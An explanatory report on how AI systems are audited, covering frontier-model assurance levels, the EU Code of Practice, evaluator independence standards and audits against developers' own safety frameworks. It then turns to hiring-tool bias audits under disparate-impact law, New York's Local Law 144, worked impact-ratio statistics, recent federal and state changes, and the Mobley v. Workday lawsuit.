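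The paper acknowledges that an engagement at AAL-1, the recommended minimum, would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. It includes the level because such engagements are already feasible and still provide better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

Higher levels cover more of the company as well as more of the model. An auditor could correctly find that a developer's public chatbot is well protected but miss an internal version with fewer restrictions, or poorly guarded model files. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for mistakes in which an auditor treats a correct finding about one part as true of the whole. They also want each report to state the conditions under which it remains valid, because its conclusions can expire within days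 if the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool.

Few firms have all the skills for this work. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the result.

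Assurance levels could make the White House accord more informative. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies that signed it have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but with no date for finishing the work. If the companies named an assurance level, outsiders would know roughly whether to expect three weeks of queries or a year of interviews and records.

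### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign, contains many of the same elements. It has a Safety and Security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, and the chapter as a minimum standard of practice. Three of the experts who helped lead the drafting, Bengio, Reuel and Anderljung, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the similarities are not surprising.

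The chapter calls for each developer to write a safety and security framework. The developer defines risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and decides how to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that the developer has to set its risk tolerance before deployment and take proportionate measures to reduce the risk. These tiers and measures resemble the thresholds and safeguards in the companies' own frameworks.

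Testing is one part of a longer risk analysis. Developers imagine how harm could occur and design their evaluations around those scenarios. After release, they monitor the model and use what they learn to update the analysis. They ultimately estimate how likely and how severe each large-scale risk is, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article on the code.

The code also requires developers to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with two exemptions. One applies when the developer can show its model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies with the code, and the other when the developer cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator. The second could matter a great deal while few people are qualified to do this work. DLA Piper notes that the drafters had discussed dropping the requirement altogether.

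The code has already influenced what companies publish. In May 2026 OpenAI issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as its foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also cites ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as influences, so developers can use general standards and risk-specific thresholds together.

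The code makes developers' frameworks more alike in form, but it leaves each developer to propose how much risk is tolerable. Two developers could both define tiers, test their models and hire outsiders, and still release models that pose different levels of danger.

### Evaluators' standards for their own work

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user. Those who get more usually work under confidential contracts, and the developer can influence when they test, what they examine and what they publish. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that the field's independence is still in question as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outsiders.

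The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, an evaluator's payment must not depend on the results, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators should be free to choose their methods, including what to measure and what counts as success or failure. The Forum recommends that developers and evaluators use its standards as a baseline when they draft contracts.

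These terms address the obvious ways a developer could influence a result, but they do less about an evaluator's hope of being hired again. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the field to move away from payment by the audited company before the field grows much larger.

McCaslin and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with 28 criteria in six categories for what a developer should publish about its chemical and biological evaluations. They wrote it because existing reports often didn't let outsiders judge how rigorous the tests were. Developers can use the standard as a checklist while writing a report, and critics can use it to grade the finished report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it to grade three developers' reports from spring 2025, which were published before the standard existed.

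Governments are working on related guidance. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents. A finding that a model gives no dangerous help to a typical user is little evidence of what a skilled and determined attacker could get from it. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which is partly aimed at outside evaluators.

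Full disclosure is harder for audits of dangerous capabilities than for most audits. A report on speech recognition can include the test recordings, but the questions and answers in a biosecurity test may be dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could get a summary while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full report.

AEF-1 and STREAM resemble the rules for financial auditors more than the rules for company accounts. They help a reader decide whether to trust a result about biological uplift. A developer and its evaluator could follow both and still have no agreed limit on uplift.

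### Auditing a developer against its own framework

Without an agreed limit, auditors often have to use the one the developer set. Brundage and colleagues want audits to draw on regulations and industry practice as well as company policies, but they acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria. An audit against a company's own framework can establish whether the company kept its promises, but not whether those promises were good enough.

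Anthropic's policy shows how narrow such a check can be. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If Anthropic set a threshold too high and released a model that gave an amateur real help with a weapon, the review could still be favourable, provided the company had published its risk report on time and the right people had approved it.

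A developer can also change the criterion. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, it replaced this approach with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to meeting the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The company argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

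Anthropic's argument may be right, but an auditor who checked the company against its policy in 2025 and again in 2026 would have been checking different promises. Smaller changes cause the same problem. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That reason is sensible, and Anthropic disclosed both the lapse and the change, but a company could make the same change just to get an easier audit.

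The White House accord may produce more audits of this kind. According to Stan, the companies agreed to have "minimum internal standards" for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may start work before the standards are finished. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, has criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". If the company still writes the criteria, hiring an outside auditor addresses only her objection to self-grading.

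Supporters reply that checking claims is a worthwhile first step. At present, customers and governments have to take many statements about safety on trust. An AAL-2 audit could find that a developer's staff ignore an excellent policy when under pressure to release a product. Testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States has already found safety problems before release, and developers then fixed them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists confirming a developer's claims as one use of outside assessment. Once a company's promises are public and have been checked, others can compare them and ask for more. GovAI notes that company frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

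This is a good argument for starting now, but a less convincing one for treating a clean report as evidence of safety. The company with the vaguest framework would be the least likely to fail its audit. Comparing two companies would also mean little if one set a stricter threshold than the other.

An auditor can also comment on the criterion it applies. For example, it might report that a company followed its policy but that the policy's threshold leaves out a plausible threat. Anthropic's arrangements for external review allow something like this. The reviewer sees a nearly unredacted risk report, assesses its reasoning and the overall level of risk, and can publish disagreements. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and requires it only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and omits information that outsiders would need, or when the trust that helps govern the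 company asks for a review.

Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of simply accepting the company's. That would make the audit more demanding, but it would also give private auditors a say in how much danger the public should bear. Anthropic, whose framework auditors might use as a criterion, thinks third parties should ideally oversee all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate, possibly through national regulation.

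### The neglect of everyday harms

Another objection is that attention to weapons and catastrophes leaves too little for the harms that AI does every day. A model could be useless to a terrorist and still give bad medical advice, encourage a lonely teenager to depend on it or help an employer reject qualified women. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks; the company says it addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects.

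Brundage and colleagues propose a broader scope than the companies' frameworks usually have. Their four categories are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. In their comparison, the EU's code covers the first three fully and the fourth in part, while the California and New York laws omit the fourth. Among government evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute gives priority to chemical, biological and cyber misuse because the harm could be so large, but it also tests whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe.

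To check their categories, Brundage and colleagues went through the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm, but excluded the others. The proposal doesn't cover companies that merely use someone else's model, or older hiring programs that are not frontier systems. The database is also a poor source for some harms, such as discrimination. A person whom a screening tool rejects seldom knows how it treated other applicants, so discrimination may appear only when someone compares selection rates across thousands of people.

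The paper does not claim that frontier audits are sufficient, and it calls for other assessments of how AI behaves in particular high-risk settings. The two kinds of audit can coexist, since an employer can calculate selection rates without access to a model's inner workings. But they compete for regulators' attention and, to some extent, for money and skilled people. There is a strong case for having the few specialists who can test for biological uplift work on weapons criteria, because a single failure could do so much harm. The case for putting those criteria first is much weaker in an audit of a hiring tool, where the people at risk are the applicants and the auditor can count how many of them the tool rejects.

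## The case for criteria written for the use, with hiring as the example

People who want criteria written for each use focus on the decisions in which a system does harm, such as when a particular employer uses a résumé-screening program to reject an applicant. They want the auditor to find out who applied, who passed the screening, and whether the program measured anything the job requires. Neither a certificate for the developer's management system nor a report on what information the underlying model can give about pathogens covers these questions.

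Civil-rights groups have made this case for years. In December 2022, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the American Civil Liberties Union and several other groups published civil-rights standards for hiring tools. They asked for audits before an employer uses a tool and at intervals afterwards, and for evidence that the tool measures ability to do the essential parts of the job. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

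Bogen also argues that a test of one harm against a defined measure is more likely than a broad review to lead to action, because a regulator or customer can attach a consequence to the result. Some advocates want employers to measure disparities in advance so that rejected applicants can later challenge them under civil-rights law. But Bogen warns against pursuing specific tests at the expense of broader inquiry, since an auditor who checks only one measure will miss harms nobody thought to define.

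What counts as wrongful depends on the kind of decision. Banks lawfully use credit scores to predict whether a borrower will repay, but New York City bars most employers from using credit history to choose staff. A landlord can defend a screening policy by pointing to a valid interest, such as getting the rent paid, while an employer has to connect its policy to the job. The available evidence differs too. Large US employers collect data on their workers' race and sex, but federal rules generally stop lenders from asking borrowers for this information except on mortgages, so an auditor of car loans may have to estimate race from surnames and addresses. A single "fairness" criterion for lending, housing and hiring would need so many exceptions that it would amount to three criteria.

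### Disparate impact in three steps

The US law behind most hiring audits is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Intentional discrimination violates the law, and so can disparate impact, where a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a group defined by one of these traits.

The Supreme Court established this second route in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out how a claim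 proceeds.

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. A general imbalance in the workforce is not enough. In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected a claim against an Alaskan salmon cannery that rested on the different racial make-up of its cannery and non-cannery jobs. Someone suing over a résumé screener has to separate the screener's effect from that of the interviews and everything else.
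2. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

Employers usually meet the second step with a validation study. Federal guidelines describe three types. A criterion-related study checks whether scores predict performance, for example by comparing call-centre workers' test scores with their later ratings. A content study checks whether the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study checks whether the test measures a trait, such as attention to detail, that matters for success in the job.

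For the third step, suppose a screener marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which lowers the scores of women who took time off to raise children. If the program predicts performance just as well without that variable, the applicant can cite that version as an alternative. Searching for alternatives is faster with software than it was with paper tests, because a vendor can train many versions of a model and compare them in an afternoon, but someone still has to do the search.

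### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies set a rough threshold for how large a disparity matters. Under their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the agencies would generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact, if it was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if an employer selects 50 percent of male applicants, the threshold for women is 40 percent.

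The rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive has made the applicant pool unusual. The four-fifths line is therefore a guide for enforcement agencies and does not determine whether an employer broke the law.

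The guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. An employer who falls below the threshold is supposed to produce a validation study, and much of the current dispute is about that requirement.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, which the New York City Council passed in 2021, requires employers to have the ratio in the federal guidelines audited. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit of the tool within the past year.

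The law covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, software meets the second condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer who treats the score as one of several equal factors.

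The auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement. They cannot have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and they cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The city does not require auditors to have accreditation or any particular qualification, and the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor.

How the auditor calculates the impact ratio depends on what the tool produces. If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool produces scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample, then divides each share by the highest one.

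The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of them, such as Asian women, which can reveal disparities that the single categories hide. For example, an employer might have 100 applicants in each of four groups and select 20 Black women, 40 Black men, 40 white women and 20 white men. Women and men each have a selection rate of 30 percent, as do Black and white applicants, so every single-category ratio is 1.0, but the ratio for Black women is 0.5. However, seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes make fourteen combinations, and at a small employer some will contain only a few people. The rules let the auditor leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2 percent of the data, if they explain why and still report the numbers.

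Auditors normally use records of how the tool has treated real applicants. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' data if it contributed its own data to the audit or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain where it came from. A pooled audit can hide a problem at one employer, because a program that treats men and women evenly across fifty companies combined may still reject women disproportionately at the one company that hires mechanics.

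Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary on its website that includes the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the number whose category is unknown, and the rates and ratios for every category. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days beforehand. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

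Local Law 144 supplies a criterion that is measurable in the accountants' sense, but it sets no pass mark. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.4, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, although an applicant might use the figure in a discrimination claim. The Center for Democracy & Technology considers the law's scope too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour meaningfully.

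### One ratio, two employers

Two imaginary employers use the same screening tool and get the same impact ratio.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 150 of 500 (30%) | 55 of 250 (22%) | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| Small employer | 30 of 100 (30%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 0.73 | 1.0 |

Both fall below four-fifths. The last column holds a standard statistic for comparing two proportions, which measures how large the gap is compared with the variation that chance alone would produce:

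z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the two selection rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. At the large employer, p is 205 out of 750, or 27.3 percent, and the denominator is about 3.5 percentage points. The 8-point gap is 2.3 times that. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 2 percent of the time. At the small employer, p is the same, but with fewer applicants the denominator is 7.7 points, and a gap of 8 points or more would appear by chance about 30 percent of the time.

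An auditor of the large employer can reasonably report that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. US courts have often treated a difference of more than two or three standard deviations as a sign of something other than chance, so the figure could help an applicant with the first step of a claim. It does not show that the tool caused the gap, since, for example, more people in group A may have had a licence that the job legally requires. It also does not show that the employer broke the law, which depends on the second and third steps as well.

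For the small employer, the auditor can report the ratio but should add that there are too few data to support a conclusion. A 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 points in group B's favour to about 23 points against it. That range includes both no disparity and a severe one, so the auditor should not conclude that the tool is fair. One more selection from group B would have raised the ratio from 0.73 to 0.80. The sensible next step is to collect more data or examine directly how the tool scores people.

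With very large numbers of applicants, the two measures can disagree the other way. If an employer selects 3,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 2,700 of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.90, well above the line, but z is 4.7. The gap is almost certainly real, and the employer would have selected 300 more people from the second group at the first group's rate. An audit report that contains only the ratio will often wrongly alarm readers about small employers and wrongly reassure them about large ones.

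The median method for scores can also mislead, because it compares groups at the middle of the range when an employer may make its decisions near the top. Suppose the large employer's tool produces scores, and 260 of the 500 people in group A and 115 of the 250 in group B score above the median. The shares are 52 and 46 percent, so the published impact ratio is 0.88. But this employer interviews only the 205 highest scorers, 150 from group A and 55 from group B, and the impact ratio for interviews is still 0.73.

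### What the ratio leaves out

The biggest omission is validity. A program that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.0 in any large sample, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to everyone who had worked for the qualifications. A swimming test for lifeguards might have a low ratio for some group and still be proper. An auditor who reports only the ratio has covered part of the first legal step but has not addressed the second, which concerns validity.

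Local Law 144 does not require ratios by disability or age. Age would be easy to add where employers know applicants' birth dates. Disability is harder because many applicants do not disclose one, and because a tool that works for a wheelchair user may fail someone with a stammer, a difference that a single selection rate for "disabled applicants" would hide. It is often better to check individual cases, such as whether an applicant could ask for a different kind of assessment and got it. Foley & Lardner's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI* cites an example from that state's rules of a tool that analyses tone of voice or facial expressions, which could disadvantage people because of a disability, race or national origin.

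The impact ratio also leaves out people who never applied. The California Civil Rights Council (2024), the state body that writes rules on employment discrimination, heard from experts that employers commonly use algorithmic tools at every stage of hiring, beginning with recruitment. If software shows an advertisement for engineers mostly to men, few women apply. The screening tool that comes next can select those women at the same rate as the men and so have an excellent impact ratio.

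The ratio is still useful despite these gaps. It is inexpensive to calculate, two auditors with the same data will get the same figure, and it can reveal a disparity that no rejected applicant could detect alone. An employer who wanted a fuller audit would add a significance test, the ratio at the cut-off the employer actually uses, a validation study, a check on accommodations, and evidence about who saw the advertisement.

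### Standards on bias and a framework for hiring

Several standards bodies have written about bias in general. IEEE 7003, which the engineers' association IEEE published in January 2025, sets out a process in which developers identify the people a system affects, examine whether the data represent them, assess the risks, and record their choices in a "bias profile" that they keep up to date. An auditor could use the standard to check whether a vendor did this work before selling a résumé screener, but it does not set an acceptable impact ratio.

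ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) describes techniques for reducing unwanted bias in machine-learning systems that classify things or estimate quantities, at stages from the choice of data onwards. That description fits a program that scores résumés fairly well, and a chatbot that conducts interviews less well. The standard is also general, so its users have to check each technique against the law for their own use. One technique in the wider research literature sets a different cut-off for each group to even out the results, which Title VII has forbidden for employment tests since 1991. A developer could therefore follow good technical practice on bias and still give an employer an illegal tool, which is a strong argument for criteria specific to hiring.

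The AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework is the closest thing to a common framework for hiring. The Partnership on Employment & Accessible Technology, a project with funding from the US Department of Labor, published it in September 2024 and based it on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It is written for employers, who mostly buy their tools, and pays particular attention to disabled applicants. Its ten areas include legal requirements, working with vendors, assessing impacts, providing accommodations, overseeing the tool and monitoring it. NIST advises organisations to map the people a system affects, and an employer applying that advice to hiring would ask how a blind applicant gets through the online assessment and whom to contact if it fails.

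The framework is voluntary guidance. It fills some of the gaps in Local Law 144 if an employer turns its advice into commitments an auditor can test, such as answering every accommodation request within three working days. It does not specify how large a disparity is tolerable or how strong the proof of validity has to be. In the United States those have been legal questions, and the law is changing.

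### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on assessing adverse impact in AI hiring tools.

The Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026, concluding that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII, including the 1978 guidelines, is unconstitutional because it allows liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. The opinion keeps the three steps but makes each much easier for employers. Applicants must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. Background checks, aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumed job-related, and only an irrational or arbitrary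 practice can create liability. An alternative must serve the employer just as well, including on cost. On this reading, disparate impact is a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination, and statistics can still be one piece of evidence for it.

Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The federal government's personnel office removed the 1978 guidelines from its regulations effective 31 July 2026, although federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed selection procedures (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission has said it will no longer bring disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).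 In October the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

The four-fifths rule may be withdrawn next. The EEOC sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. It also reports that the EEOC does not expect the change to affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

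Title VII is still in force. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute, an Office of Legal Counsel opinion does not bind the courts, and applicants can sue without the government's help. Former leaders of the federal agencies called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. An employer that stops validating its tests because it no longer expects the EEOC to act could have no defence when an applicant sues.

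Auditors have also lost the four-fifths rule as a public benchmark. Nobody in the AI industry wrote it, and auditors could cite it without choosing a threshold themselves. They can still calculate the ratio after a rescission, but they would have to explain why 0.8 continues to matter.

### California and Colorado

By contrast, rules from the California Civil Rights Council that took effect on 1 October 2025 make clear that an employer can break state law by using an automated system that discriminates, either directly or through disparate impact. Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025) lists age, disability and religious creed among the protected characteristics, so the rules extend well beyond the categories in Local Law 144. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years.

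California's rules make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim and to the defence, but they do not require a bias audit. According to Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025), that evidence covers the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing as well as its results. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* (2025) predicts that this will increase the pressure on employers to test. The advantage over New York's approach is that a court can give little weight to a thin audit that would satisfy Local Law 144. The disadvantage is that an employer cannot know before a lawsuit how much testing is enough.

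Separate California privacy rules apply from 1 January 2027 to larger businesses that let software make significant decisions without human involvement. These businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception for hiring tools that assess only ability to do the job, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. A business that relies on the exception would need evidence of validity as well as evidence on disparities, a combination that Local Law 144 does not require.

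Colorado passed the most ambitious law and then cut it back. Its 2024 act would have imposed a duty of care, a risk-management programme and impact assessments. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). In May the governor signed a replacement that drops all three requirements (National Law Review, *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions*, 2026).

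The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in hiring, lending, housing, insurance, education, health care and public services. An employer must give notice that it uses an automated tool to influence a decision. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what the decision was and what role the tool played. The rejected person can ask to correct inaccurate data and for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, relevant evidence and the authority to overturn the decision, and must not default to the tool's output.

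An auditor could easily check many of these duties, such as whether the explanation went out within 30 days. But the act sets no measure of disparity and requires no bias audit, so an employer could send every notice on time while the tool rejected women at twice the rate of men. Existing discrimination law would still apply, and the act divides fault between the employer and the developer according to how much each contributed to the violation. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, which gives developers a reason to test their own products.

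The state is still writing the detailed rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the October draft go beyond the statute, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations want stronger rules.

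### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched lawsuit over AI in hiring is against a software vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, who filed it in 2023, alleges disparate impact by race, age and disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting tools and been rejected every time. HR Dive reports that some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that a machine had made them.

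In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified an age-discrimination collective action, which lets Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join. Workday speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Judge Rita Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to withhold notice. In March 2026 she held that the federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on that point, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026).

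A ruling of 22 June 2026 let claims against Workday under California law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening applicants for an employer, whether or not the employer is liable. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, and the judge found this connection to the state sufficient even for applicants who live elsewhere. She also allowed one plaintiff to argue that hiring software can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of them. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

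These rulings concern who may sue and on what grounds. The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The case still gives vendors a reason to commission their own audits instead of leaving them to each customer. It also shows that a narrow audit criterion can miss what a later dispute is about. A Local Law 144 audit would cover neither age, the ground on which Mobley may contact other applicants, nor the proxies for illness.

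### Whether group measures push employers towards quotas

The main objection to group measures, which the Office of Legal Counsel argues with some force, is that they push employers to match selection rates across groups. Nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another. If a disparity exposes an employer to a lawsuit, and defending the requirement takes an expensive study, matching the rates is the cheapest response. The opinion counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of validation study under the 1978 guidelines. In the worked example, the large employer could reach an impact ratio of 0.80 by selecting five more people from group B, without changing the tool.

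New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam. White firefighters did better than others, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for believing it would have lost such a claim.

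Title VII has some protection against this. A disparity alone is not unlawful, an employer may keep a test it can justify, and the statute states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. Picking five extra people from group B because of their race would be illegal, as would adjusting their scores. The objection is therefore about incentives, and it is strongest against a criterion that consists only of a fixed ratio. Local Law 144 sets no fixed ratio, so any result passes, though an employer that must publish its figures may still want them to look good.

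If a criterion pairs the ratio with evidence of validity, an employer can respond honestly to a low ratio by checking whether the tool's requirements predict good work and removing those that don't. The majority in *Ricci* accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The Office of Legal Counsel is stricter, and regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

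In California, not testing for bias can count against an employer, and if the courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's view, so could acting on a test's results for the wrong reason. An employer that drops the penalty for employment gaps would then be legally safer if its records show that gaps did not predict performance than if they show only that the impact ratio was too low.

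## The case for public authorities setting the limits

Some people would leave the tests in an AI audit to engineers but have legislatures, regulators or courts decide which results are good enough, because measuring a risk is different from accepting it. Suppose call-centre software has an error rate four percentage points higher for callers from Glasgow than for callers from London, and the supplier could halve the gap by spending £2 million on new recordings. Engineers can measure the gap and estimate the cost, but they cannot tell from those figures whether the supplier owes the Glasgow callers the improvement. A committee made up mostly of suppliers is badly placed to decide this for the callers, because suppliers save money by not acting while callers put up with the errors.

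Standards bodies often avoid setting limits. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, and ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each organisation to set its own. Such standards are easier to agree on and suit many industries, but, as Goodman warned, complying with one does not prove that the risk is acceptable. They also leave open how much variation between groups is permissible, a question CDT raised with the NTIA. A committee of speech engineers that set the limit at two percentage points would be making policy on discrimination.

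Public authorities have answered such questions for other hazards. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-1,000 annual risk of death as roughly the most a worker should face, and one in 10,000 as the most for a member of the public. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 micrograms per litre, after a long argument about the cost to small towns. Toxicologists advised on the figure, but officials chose it, so people who objected knew whom to hold responsible in court or at elections.

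The line between choosing a measure and setting an acceptable limit is less clear than these examples suggest. New York City's seemingly technical rule that bias audits compare scores at the median can hide disparities among the top scorers, and so affects which applicants' complaints an audit can support. Supporters of public limits therefore have reason to want a public say in the measure too, although choosing a measure requires much more expertise from a legislature than picking a number.

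### Essential requirements and harmonised standards in the EU

The European Union splits the decision between lawmakers and standards bodies. Since the 1980s it has regulated products such as toys by writing broad "essential requirements" into law and asking private standards organisations for the technical detail. The AI Act of 2024 extends this method to high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants.

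Under the act, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must reduce the risks until those that remain are "acceptable". The European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that specify what such words mean in practice. The Commission assesses each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then demonstrate compliance some other way.

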